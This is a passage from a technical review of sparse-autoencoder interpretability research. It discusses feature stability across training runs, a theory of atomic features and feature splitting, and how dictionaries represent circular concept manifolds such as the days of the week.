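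Choi and colleagues tested the method on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. After they matched features between runs, the average cosine similarity of the decoder directions was 0.84 for ConSDL, 0.82 for a matching-pursuit design and 0.73 for TopK. But the matching-pursuit dictionaries contained many duplicates, and the values of their matched features had an average correlation of only 0.49, compared with 0.78 for ConSDL. Matryoshka dictionaries had the lowest average cosine similarity, at 0.53 overall and only 0.37 on CLIP. This is evidence against treating an individual Matryoshka feature, or its place in a hierarchy, as a fixed part of the model.

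Duplicate directions can inflate the average cosine similarity between matched directions in two dictionaries. Suppose a dictionary has ten directions, of which five recur exactly in another run and five have matches with a cosine similarity of 0.4. The average is 0.7. If both runs instead learn three copies of each recurring direction, the average rises to 0.85, although the extra copies add no new directions.

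When Choi and colleagues left out the penalty on similar features, the average cosine was 0.85 on CLIP and 0.84 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.78 and 0.81 for the full method in the same settings. But removing duplicates at a cosine threshold of 0.6 deleted 41% and 29% of the features and lowered the averages to 0.78 and 0.79, which eliminated the apparent advantage of leaving out the penalty. Some of the deleted features may have been distinct, since a threshold of 0.6 counts features up to 53 degrees apart as duplicates. Stricter thresholds deleted fewer features and changed the averages less.

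ConSDL runs can agree on narrow features as well as broad ones, so more agreement does not mean less splitting. On CLIP, the widest ConSDL dictionaries had about 9,000 features that recurred with an average cosine above 0.7, compared with about 4,000 for ReLU dictionaries. Where a ReLU dictionary had one feature for beer bottles, ConSDL had five, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The five had similar directions, with pairwise cosines of around 0.5 and Jaccard indices over images between 0.36 and 0.57.

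### Whether unstable features are artifacts

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. This is a natural conclusion, because a feature that depends on the random seed used to train the dictionary depends on something outside the model. However, seed dependence is evidence against a feature being real only if training could be expected to find the same features every time.

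Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs with different amounts of data converge on the same features under four conditions. The runs must share an objective, the data must represent the full distribution well enough, training must reach the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. If the runs produce different features, at least one condition has failed, but the difference alone doesn't show which. Paulo and Belrose think training fails to reach the best solution because the loss has many local optima. That would be a weakness of the training method, and the model could still have definite features.

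The fourth condition can fail even when the data have a clear structure. For example, three features may have directions in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Adding the first and third, each with value 1, gives the second with value 1, so an observer who sees only the sum cannot tell whether one feature was present or two. Such coincidences are common when many features share a plane and several are active at once, and different dictionaries can divide the same plane in different ways.

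*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained TopK dictionaries with different seeds on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed but did not reliably recover the 20. The features they learned for that part of the data still occupied similar subspaces across runs, so the unstable features came from a real structure, the plane, but their individual directions were arbitrary. The researchers recovered some of the original 20 by looking at inputs with only one active unstable feature.

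Real dictionaries seem to show a similar pattern. According to earlier work summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and they cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. But a feature that contributes little on average can still be important. For example, a feature for Supreme Court citations contributes nothing on most text but could matter a great deal in a legal document.

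It is also unsafe to infer that a feature is real because it recurs across runs. All runs optimize the same objective, which can distort their features in the same way. In the toy model of Anders and colleagues, autoencoders mostly learned the same four composites, although the data contained four simpler features. Choi and colleagues found that agreement between runs closely tracked recovery of the true features on synthetic data, with correlations of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for values. But the features in that data occurred independently, so it lacked the correlations between features that lead to composites and absorption.

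Groups of features may be more stable than their members. Choi and colleagues clustered the features of CLIP dictionaries by decoder direction and compared the cluster centres between runs. A score of 1 means that the centres agreed as well as they do when a single dictionary is clustered repeatedly. ConSDL scored 1 with 192 features per cluster and 0.88 with three, and its lead over other designs was larger for small clusters. Broad groups are therefore safer to compare across dictionaries than single features. But part of this stability comes from averaging, since the centre of a large cluster can stay in place while the features inside it change.

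## A test of whether splitting ends in very large dictionaries

In the comparisons so far, widening a dictionary often replaced a broad feature with narrower ones, and many features had no counterpart in another dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a model with one fixed set of features would produce both results. They attribute splitting to dictionaries having too few entries or allowing too few to be active at once, and predict that the broad feature will return once neither limit is too tight. When they tested this on dictionaries with up to 131,072 entries, some broad features did return, although the number of active entries may matter more than the width.

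### Why a fixed set of atoms would be unique

The theory starts from one postulate, a strict form of the idea that networks store features as directions. For every text $x$, the model's representation $f(x)$ is exactly a sum of a few directions from a fixed list:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Peng and colleagues call these features atomic. Each of the $M$ directions $a_i$ has length 1, no value $z_i(x)$ is negative, and at most $K$ values are above zero for any one text. The values must also be recoverable from the sum. To guarantee this, the postulate requires that for some constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, every list of numbers $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries satisfies

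$$\Big\|\sum_i v_i a_i\Big\| \ge \gamma\, \|v\|$$

If two different lists of values gave the same representation, their difference would be a nonzero $v$ whose sum is zero, which the condition forbids. When $K$ is at least 2, the condition also excludes the earlier example of three directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, because the first minus the second plus the third is zero.

Peng and colleagues give computer-checked proofs that such a set of atoms is unique in a strong sense if every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with sufficiently varied values. If another dictionary with $m$ entries, at most $k$ of them active at once, meets the same condition and reproduces every representation exactly, then $k$ must be at least $K$, however large $m$ is. If $m$ is below $M$, $k$ must be at least $2K$. If $m = M$ and $k = K$, the dictionary consists of the atoms themselves. The theorem does not cover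 dictionaries that have more than $M$ entries and use $K$ or more at a time.

By analogy, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree by itself, they would then have to combine "sidewalktree" with a second word, "nosidewalk". They would have as many words as someone with "tree" and "sidewalk", but would need two of them to describe a lone tree. If $t$ and $s$ are the directions for tree and sidewalk, the invented words are $t + s$ and $-s$, which sum to $t$. These words cannot describe a sidewalk by itself, because that would take a negative amount of "nosidewalk".

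The theorem relies heavily on the requirement that values vary. A composite such as "red triangle" fits only one ratio of strengths, so if the strengths vary freely, no finite list of composites can reproduce every combination exactly with only one active entry.

### How a dictionary that is too small can still find atoms

Real dictionaries probably have fewer entries than the model has features, and they only approximate the activations. The main theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms numbered from most to least common, and let

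$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

This is the combined frequency of all the atoms that would be left out if the dictionary kept only the $m$ most common. Suppose a dictionary has $m$ entries, at most $K$ of them active at once, and a squared error within a constant factor of the best possible. It then recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\, T(m)$$

Recovery means that some entry has nearly the same direction as the atom and fires on nearly the same texts. The constant $C$ depends on how close the match must be, but not on $m$ or $M$.

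The proof begins with the dictionary that keeps the $m$ most frequent atoms. Its average squared error is at most $K \times T(m)$, so a nearly optimal dictionary must also have a small error. It must therefore accurately reconstruct most combinations that contain a frequent atom. Peng and colleagues show that for each such combination, some set of $K$ learned features spans almost the same subspace. The combinations containing atom $i$ share only that atom, so the matching sets of learned features must share a single feature, which points in nearly the same direction as atom $i$.

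This argument holds only if any two atoms occur separately often enough. It also assumes that each text has exactly $K$ active atoms, with values spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the number of atoms it covers grows in proportion to $m^{1-1/\alpha}$, where $m$ is the dictionary's width. With $\alpha = 2$, widening a dictionary 256-fold, from 512 to 131,072 entries, would increase the guaranteed number only 16-fold. Peng and colleagues found much better results in simulation, using data generated from 4,096 known atoms with $\alpha = 1.6$ and 8 active at a time. At all widths from 128 to 2,048, between 94% and 96% of the learned features had a counterpart with a similar firing pattern in every wider dictionary. Under the formula, the guaranteed number would grow less than threefold over that range.

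A strict hierarchy breaks the rule that atoms must occur apart, because a child never occurs without its parent. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children, with one child active at a time. A wide enough dictionary has entries that fire on nearly the same texts as the parent and each child. The theorem does not guarantee their directions, since for any $\lambda \ge 0$

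$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\, a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

and both sides use features that fire on the same texts.

With a negative $\lambda$, this equation describes absorption, because the child's direction gains some of the parent's and the parent's value falls. In the derivation by Chanin and colleagues, both values were 1, so the parent's value could fall to exactly zero. Here a child can be much stronger than its parent, so on some texts the parent's value would have to be negative. The theorem avoids absorption partly because it assumes that the strengths of parent and child vary widely.

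### Features that survive in wider dictionaries

The theory leads to three predictions. Many features in a small dictionary should have matches in all larger ones, because dictionaries of every size contain the most common atoms. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that occur often in both. In some hierarchies, a large enough dictionary should contain both the parent and its children. If features only became narrower as dictionaries grew, few broad features would remain, and a parent that disappeared at one size would not reappear at a larger one.

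Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search engines can use to find similar texts. The team computed vectors for about 90 million texts, including questions, answers and encyclopedia passages, and trained TopK dictionaries with nine widths from 512 to 131,072. The number of active entries rose with width, from 32 to 64 and then 128.

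The test compared two dictionaries by finding the largest possible one-to-one matching between their decoder directions, where each matched pair had a cosine of at least 0.7. A feature persists if it has a match in every larger dictionary. At width 4,096, 72.6% of features persisted for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. The next table gives more detail for Gemini, including a control in which the smaller dictionary always had 128 active entries.

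| Width | Persist, original sparsity | Persist, 128 active entries | Match at same width with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 43% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 59% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

The last column, measured at the original sparsity, helps separate the effect of width from that of the random seed. At 32,768 entries, two dictionaries of equal width share only 54% of their features, so the 48% that persist in both wider dictionaries is close to what one could expect from a change of seed alone. At 512 entries, changing the seed alters few features, but about 40% do not persist, mainly because of the change in width and sparsity.

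The cosine threshold can miss splitting. An equal blend of a parent and one child has a cosine of about 0.71 with the parent's direction, so it could count as a match even if it fires only for that child. Peng and colleagues also matched features by the correlation between their values, again with a threshold of 0.7, and found that 59.7% of Gemini features and 66.4% of Nemotron features persisted at width 4,096. This is better evidence of persistence, but a rare feature that fires on half of the parent's cases would also have a correlation of about 0.71. The tests can therefore miss a split into two equal parts, though not a split into many small ones.

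Firing rates support the same conclusion. Wider dictionaries had about as many common features as narrow ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. By contrast, k-means clusters, which assign each text to exactly one group, all became smaller as their number grew. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that in dictionaries for single tokens, most features fire less often as width grows from about 16,000 to 524,000. This is compatible with the first result, because adding many rare features lowers the typical firing rate even if every common feature remains. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an earlier study of text embeddings, also found both recurring and new features in larger dictionaries.

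To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 entries on five mixtures of the texts. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across mixtures. Principal components, the orthogonal directions along which data vary most, matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%. This is a weak baseline, because components with similar variances can rotate freely when the data change slightly. Some mixtures also shared datasets. In the two pairs that had none in common, features that were frequent in both mixtures were much more likely to match, which is stronger evidence.

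Frequency also predicted which features persisted across widths, as the theory requires, though only weakly in the smallest dictionaries. But a theory with weaker claims would predict this too, because any common pattern, including a composite, is worth an entry in dictionaries of many widths. The theory's prediction that lost parent features return is more distinctive.

### A first-letter feature that disappears and returns

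Peng and colleagues tested the third prediction with three hierarchies: the first letter and first two letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the learned feature and firing threshold with the best F1 score on part of the data, then tested them on the rest. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest with dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 entries.

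In Gemini, the feature for words starting with "a" shows the predicted loss and return. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of held-out words on which the best "a" feature fired.

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate features fired on most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as" in place of a general "a" feature. Each of these features had a direction that also contained some of the "a" direction, as in absorption. The widest dictionary had a general "a" feature and more specific features that fired on 75% to 87% of their own words. Several other letters showed a similar dip and recovery.

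The widest Gemini dictionary also had about 115,000 pairs of features that looked like parents and children, such as food and potatoes, or jazz and John Coltrane. A pair qualified if the parent was active in at least 70% of the child's cases, allowing for sampling error, and the child was active in at most half of the parent's cases. The parent could thus be inactive in up to about 30% of the child's cases.

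The continent results depend on the wording of the input. Peng and colleagues embedded questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because without the question no dictionary reliably identified a city's continent. The feature may therefore be part of how the model represents a question about continents more than how it represents the city.

### The number of active entries

The limit on how many entries a dictionary can use at once may explain the dip more simply than width does. The dictionary with 2,048 entries could use only 32 at a time, while the widest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active entries too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active entries. This control covered only five of the nine widths and left out 2,048, so it could have missed a narrow dip. Still, because of this result,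 the return of the "a" feature is not clear evidence that width alone restores lost parents.

*Sparse but Wrong* explains how features are distorted when the limit on the number of active entries is too low. Suppose only one entry may be active per input. A parent feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with its child on another 40%. Both features have value 1 whenever they occur, and their directions are at right angles. An entry for the parent alone leaves an average squared error of 0.4, because it misses the child whenever both occur. An entry that mixes parent and child in the ratio 3 to 2 reduces that error to about 0.15.

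The same pressure exists in larger dictionaries. The paper considers features at right angles and autoencoders whose encoder and decoder share weights. It proves that if some inputs have more features than the dictionary allows active entries, the true features are not even a local minimum of the error. In a simulation with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, a dictionary limited to 5 active entries reached an error of 2.73, while the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Judging dictionaries by their reconstruction at a fixed sparsity can therefore favour the wrong one. Later in training, lowering a limit that had been too high fully repaired the features, but raising one that had been too low did not.

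The best number of active entries also depends on width. In that simulation, a dictionary with room for only the 25 most common features worked best with a limit near 7.6, the average number of those features present, instead of 11. In the first table, allowing 128 active entries removed the dip in the "a" feature but reduced persistence at all three widths for Gemini, by as much as 16 percentage points at width 512. Persistence may have fallen because 128 is too many for a small dictionary.

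Nobody knows the right number of active entries for a real model. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes looking for the number at which decoder directions are, on average, closest to being at right angles to each other, since mixing the same feature into several entries makes their directions more similar. This method found the correct number in simulations. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B it suggested about 200, near the number at which small sets of features were best at classifying texts. Most public dictionaries have fewer than 100 active entries. The average angle often barely changes over a wide range of numbers, so the method is better at ruling out numbers that are too low than at finding the best one. One number may also not suit every feature, since at 750 active entries some features in the same layer seemed less mixed than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

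These findings agree with Jakub Dvořák's result that absorption falls as more entries are active.

### Composites as molecules

Peng and colleagues call a composite direction a molecule, and use molecules to explain why parents disappear and return. Suppose a model has atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog" at right angles to each other, and each input contains "pet" and either "cat" or "dog", each with value 1.

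With one entry, the best direction is proportional to $2\,\text{pet} + \text{cat} + \text{dog}$. It fires for both animals, so it looks like a "pet" feature, but it leaves an error of 0.5. With two entries, the best directions are $\text{pet} + \text{cat}$ and $\text{pet} + \text{dog}$. These reconstruct everything perfectly, but neither fires for both animals. With three entries, the dictionary can contain the atoms $\text{pet}$, $\text{cat}$ and $\text{dog}$.

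But the two molecules already have zero error, so a third entry can improve reconstruction only if the strengths vary. If the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, an entry halfway between their directions leaves an average squared error of 1/12 when it fires alone. The atoms remove this error, but they need two active entries instead of one. A dictionary that is short of active entries may therefore keep the molecules even when it has plenty of width.

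Molecules could also explain some features with several meanings. One feature in the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 entries fired on the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and geometric operations. Peng and colleagues approximated its direction by combining 17 directions from the widest dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.975. The largest contributions came from separate features for these meanings and for change in general.

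Leask and colleagues decomposed features in the opposite direction, breaking those of a large dictionary into parts that resemble the features of a smaller one. Neither decomposition shows which set of features the model uses. Treating the widest dictionary's features as atoms is a working assumption, and Peng and colleagues describe those features as proxies.

Peng and colleagues apply the same idea to the San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They suggest that these features are molecules with a shared atom for the region, much as Till had argued, and that the sparsity penalty was too high. Bricken and colleagues had instead conjectured that such clusters exist in the model. If Peng and colleagues are right, the clustered features should separate in a dictionary with enough entries and a weaker penalty. Their evidence comes from features for words starting with "a", whose median cosine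 fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072. The number of active entries also doubled between those two dictionaries, so this comparison, too, cannot show whether the drop came from the greater width or the additional active entries.

### Whether dictionaries stop at atoms

Dorrell concluded instead that splitting in large dictionaries continues until each ray of data has its own entry. Both theories can be right because they make different assumptions.

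The most important difference is how the two objectives penalise active entries. Dorrell's objective penalises the sum of their values, so merging two active entries into one lowers the penalty. Peng and colleagues allow $K$ active entries without penalty and penalise only the reconstruction error, so combining atoms has no benefit once the dictionary can use enough of them. This is also why a parent and child can coexist in their theory, while Dorrell's penalty makes such a pair unstable.

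They also impose their recovery condition on the learned dictionary, not only on the model. The condition implies that the cosine between any two entries cannot exceed $1 - \gamma^2$, which is 0.75 when $\gamma = 0.5$. This assumption rules out near-duplicates, as well as a dictionary with one entry for each of many nearly parallel activations. Ordinary training does not enforce the condition.

Dorrell also assumes nothing about where the data come from, whereas the postulate allows no variation outside the atoms. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives an example in which such variation matters. The data form two round clouds in 100 dimensions. Under a sparsity penalty, a dictionary with 1,000 entries can achieve a lower loss than the ideal pair of features, one per cloud. Even unlimited data would not stop the splitting, because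 the dictionary can use its extra entries to describe the spread within each cloud.

The experiments do not include dictionaries wide enough for the two theories to make clearly different predictions. The widest has about one entry for every 685 texts, far fewer than one per ray. Recovery of the hierarchies was also best at the top of the tested range, so it could still decline at greater widths.

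Peng and colleagues leave testing on language models' internal activations to future work. Each of these activations represents a single token in context, while an embedding represents a whole text for retrieval, so the two may differ in how many features are active and how strongly those features vary. Existing results for tokens are less encouraging, since wider dictionaries had more absorption in every design that Karvonen and colleagues compared. Repeating that comparison with many more active entries would test whether sparsity was the cause.

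The theory also gives each atom a single direction and a single strength, although Peng and colleagues suggest that curved structures can arise from several atoms firing in overlapping patterns. If a concept's values lie on a circle, splitting may not end at a natural set of atoms. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* trained dictionaries with 4, 8 and 24 entries on points from a circle and found that the larger dictionaries slightly reduced the loss by covering the circle with narrower features.

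## Days, colours and other concepts spread over many learned features

The days of the week are the best-known candidate for a concept whose values lie on a circle. In several language models, the average activations for the seven days form a ring in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Researchers call this a concept manifold, a low-dimensional and often curved shape in activation space along which the values of one concept lie. Each learned feature has only one direction, so a dictionary needs several features to represent the ring, and it may use far more than two even though the ring spans only two dimensions.

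### Finding the circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) set out to find such shapes automatically. They first needed a definition that excluded mere pairs of ordinary features, since any two can be plotted together as a cloud of points in a plane. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be. It is also reducible if the cloud can be split into a mixture of groups that never occur together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate of a point narrows the other to two possible values, and no straight line contains a large share of the points.

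Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a two-dimensional cloud of activations comes to meeting each one. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, and is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around some line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

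Engels and colleagues start their search by grouping a trained dictionary's decoder directions by cosine similarity. They then reconstruct the activations using only the features in one group, find the principal components of these partial reconstructions, and score the planes that neighbouring components span. In GPT-2, this produced 1,000 clusters, including three in which the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century form circles. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two indices, though the months ranked 105th when the indices were combined another way. The first principal component in these clusters mostly tracked how strongly the features fired, so the full shape is closer to a cone than to a flat ring. They found few other shapes that they could interpret, and they don't know whether models have few of them or the search missed them.

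The test of whether models use the circle consisted of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of a day and a number from one to seven. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly, about what guessing would give.

For the two models that could do the task, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the five main components of the activation at the day's name to positions on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The two coordinates in that plane therefore carry nearly all the information about the starting day that the model needs for this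 task.

At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the activation within the plane from the dictionary cluster also shifted the model's raw scores towards the new answer, by 2.01 compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted to these prompts. When both were applied two layers earlier, the cluster's plane had an effect of 2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost none. So the cluster as a whole represents something the model uses, even though no single feature in it could represent the circle.

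### Why a circle needs so many directions

If a dictionary can use only one feature at a time for the weekday part of an activation, it needs 32 features to cover a full circle of radius 1 with an error below 0.1. For a point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest decoder direction, the smallest possible error is $\sin\varphi$, so every point must be within about 5.7 degrees of a direction. Each direction therefore covers about 11.5 degrees. If features could have negative values, each direction would also cover the opposite arc, and 16 features would be enough.

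*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a general version of this covering argument. Let a concept occupy a patch of a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions, and let at most $k$ features be active for it at once, with $k$ below $d$. To keep the error below a small $\varepsilon$, the number of directions must be at least

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

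where $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and the size of the patch. For a circle with one active feature, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the number of directions. For a three-dimensional concept the exponent is 2, and halving the error quadruples it. The cost disappears once $k$ reaches $d$. Three nonnegative features, 120 degrees apart, can reconstruct a whole circle exactly if two of them can be active together, because every point then lies between two of the directions.

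The usual sparsity penalty favours more directions even when nothing forces the dictionary to use them. If $n$ directions are evenly spaced around the circle and each point is an exact sum of its two neighbouring directions, the average sum of the values is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

This is 1.27 for four directions, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24, and it can never fall below 1, so the gain from extra directions on a circle soon becomes very small. The saving arises for the same reason as the one for red triangles. The covering paper also proves that adding any new direction within the concept's subspace to a set of perpendicular ones lowers the loss, if the penalty is not too strong and the values are optimal. The proof does not cover TopK dictionaries, which have no such penalty.

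In an experiment with artificial data, each data point combined four concepts with between 1 and 16 dimensions each. With 64 active entries, a TopK dictionary used about 8 features for a four-dimensional concept and 32 for a 16-dimensional one. That is two per dimension, as expected if each axis needs one feature for its positive end and another for its negative end. With 32 active entries, the count stayed at 8 for four-dimensional concepts but rose to about 647 for 16-dimensional ones. The explained variance for the 16-dimensional concepts also fell from 93% to 47%. As in the experiments of Peng and colleagues, a shortage of active entries can fragment a concept when the dictionary has ample width.

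### How much of a dictionary one shape can take up

A dictionary that keeps adding features to a common shape has fewer left for rare concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models this as a problem of allocating entries. It assumes that the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a concept with $n$ entries is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, a dictionary with $N$ entries finds a number of concepts proportional to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as

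$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide would find only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were single directions. A dictionary with 100 million entries found just 3 million concepts, because nearly all its other entries represented the manifold.

Nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real network. The researchers trained dictionaries on hollow spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions and measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, with the loss still falling at 10,000 entries. Their most speculative guess for $\alpha$, based on how language models improve with size, is between 0.07 and 0.34, which would put dictionaries in the bad regime. But when the activations varied in length as well as direction, the loss stopped falling at about two entries per dimension. Varying length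 is probably the more realistic case, because the circles that Engels and colleagues found vary in strength.

The design of the encoder may explain why varying length makes such a difference. An ordinary feature fires when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold is set so that the feature fires on a 22.5-degree arc of a circle with radius 1, the feature fires on about 121 degrees at radius 2 and never fires at radius 0.5. It therefore can't cover the same narrow arc at every length. TopK has no fixed threshold, so it may not have this limitation, but these experiments did not include it.

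Very fine coverage would produce extremely close pairs of features, which are rare in published dictionaries for language models. If 32 directions covered a circle evenly, the cosine between neighbours would be 0.98. Some of the Gemma Scope dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features whose cosine with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97, but in the one dictionary that the researchers examined further, all of these neighbours were dead. A search for such close pairs would miss coarser coverage, because seven evenly spaced directions, one for each day, have a cosine of only 0.62 between neighbours.

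### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of features, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, reconstructs every point. The alternative is tiling, where many features each cover a stretch of the manifold. Tiling is called shattering when different features fire in different places with little overlap, such as one feature per weekday, and dilution when several redundant features fire at every point and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

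Capture in this sense is hard for ordinary dictionaries, because two features with nonnegative values can only represent points in the wedge between their directions, not a full circle centred on zero. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under certain conditions, but they assume a search procedure that can choose negative values.

They tested these ideas on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 entries, with between 3 and 25 active at once, and measured how well a small group of features could reconstruct each shape. The score was highest with about four active entries. Unrelated shapes shared features when fewer entries were active, and redundant features began to fire together when more were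 active. Four active entries leave only about one per shape, but most of these shapes span two to four dimensions, so the best score in this range is unlikely to mean that the dictionary fully captured every shape.

Bhalla and colleagues studied a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, using layer 19 activations from prompts about days, years, ages, temperatures, colours and other concepts. The activations for about 900 colours formed a bowl, with hue running around it, and those for years formed a helix. They then trained dictionaries of five designs, with about 33,000 or 66,000 entries. On average, as more features were chosen, the share of a concept's variance they explained kept rising well after they outnumbered the dimensions, which Bhalla and colleagues classify as dilution.

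The features were still selective. Most of the leading day features responded to a particular day. Some year features fired on years with the same final digit, while others indicated the decade. A final-digit feature represents a property that a model could use by itself, so it is not a fragment in the same sense as a feature for a short run of years. Counting the features a concept needs does not distinguish these two cases.

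Tiling could also explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries trained on the same model. Bhalla and colleagues found that features from different dictionaries matched poorly when compared by decoder direction, but much better when compared by how they fired on the values of one concept. However, any dictionary that reconstructs the model's activations well has to preserve their layout, so this agreement is better evidence about the model than about any dictionary's features.

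### Grouping features that attract or exclude one another

Cosine similarity does not reliably show which features belong to one manifold. If seven features divide a circle evenly, those for neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, but those for days three steps apart have a cosine of -0.90. Adding a shared "weekday" component equal in length to the circle's radius raises these values to 0.81 and 0.05. Engels and colleagues could still find such a group, because one of their clustering methods links features in a chain through their neighbours. This method fails if neighbouring features are less similar than the chosen threshold. It also fails under capture, where the features may be at right angles to one another.

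Co-activation misses a shattered manifold for the same reason that it misses an idealised split. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for pairs that fire together either more or less often than expected. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ fires on an input and $-1$ if it doesn't. The model gives each pattern of firing a probability $p(s)$ with

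$$\log p(s) = c + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

The constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the numbers $h_i$ account for how often each feature fires. After allowing for all the other features, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. If two features are correlated only because both follow a third, their coupling is zero.

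Mostly positive couplings within a group indicate capture, mostly negative ones indicate shattering, and a mixture indicates dilution. To find the groups, Bhalla and colleagues ignore the signs and apply the Louvain algorithm, which looks for sets of features linked strongly to each other and weakly to the rest. They then check that the values of each group's features vary in only a few dimensions. They need this check because features can exclude one another without forming a curve. Features for dog breeds, for example, might exclude one another but have no natural order.

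On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes, most clearly with 8 to 16 active entries. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues chose three features each for days, colours and temperatures and compared five measures of similarity. The Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one feature fires when another does) separated the three concepts well, but cosine similarity and the correlation between the features' values did not. The test used only nine features, and the success of conditional co-activation suggests that features for the same concept often fired together. It therefore provides little evidence about the shattered case, where negative couplings would matter most.

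Exclusion between rare features is hard to detect. If two unrelated features each fire on one token in a thousand, they will fire together only about once in a million tokens. A sample of 100,000 tokens would probably contain no joint firing whether or not the features exclude each other. A dictionary with 33,000 entries also has more than 500 million pairs to check.

When Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to a dictionary of that size, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group they had not been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. They still describe grouping after training as a workaround. Many features respond to more than one concept, which blurs the couplings, and the quality of the features limits the quality of the groups.

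### Dictionaries made of subspaces

The covering paper instead proposes a subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), in which each dictionary entry is a group of several directions. For an activation $x$, group $k$ computes a short vector of coefficients $p_k = E_k x$, which can be negative. SASA keeps the $s$ groups whose vectors have the largest norms and sets the others to zero. The reconstruction is the sum of $D_k p_k$ over the groups it keeps, where the columns of $D_k$ are the group's directions.

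This is block sparsity, which limits the number of active groups but doesn't penalize using several directions within a group. A single group can therefore represent a whole circle. A further penalty, the sum of the singular values of $D_k E_k$, discourages using more dimensions in a group than necessary. For one concept whose values are spread evenly over a sphere, the paper proves that the best solution uses a single group, which spans exactly the concept's subspace. The proof doesn't extend to activations that combine several concepts.

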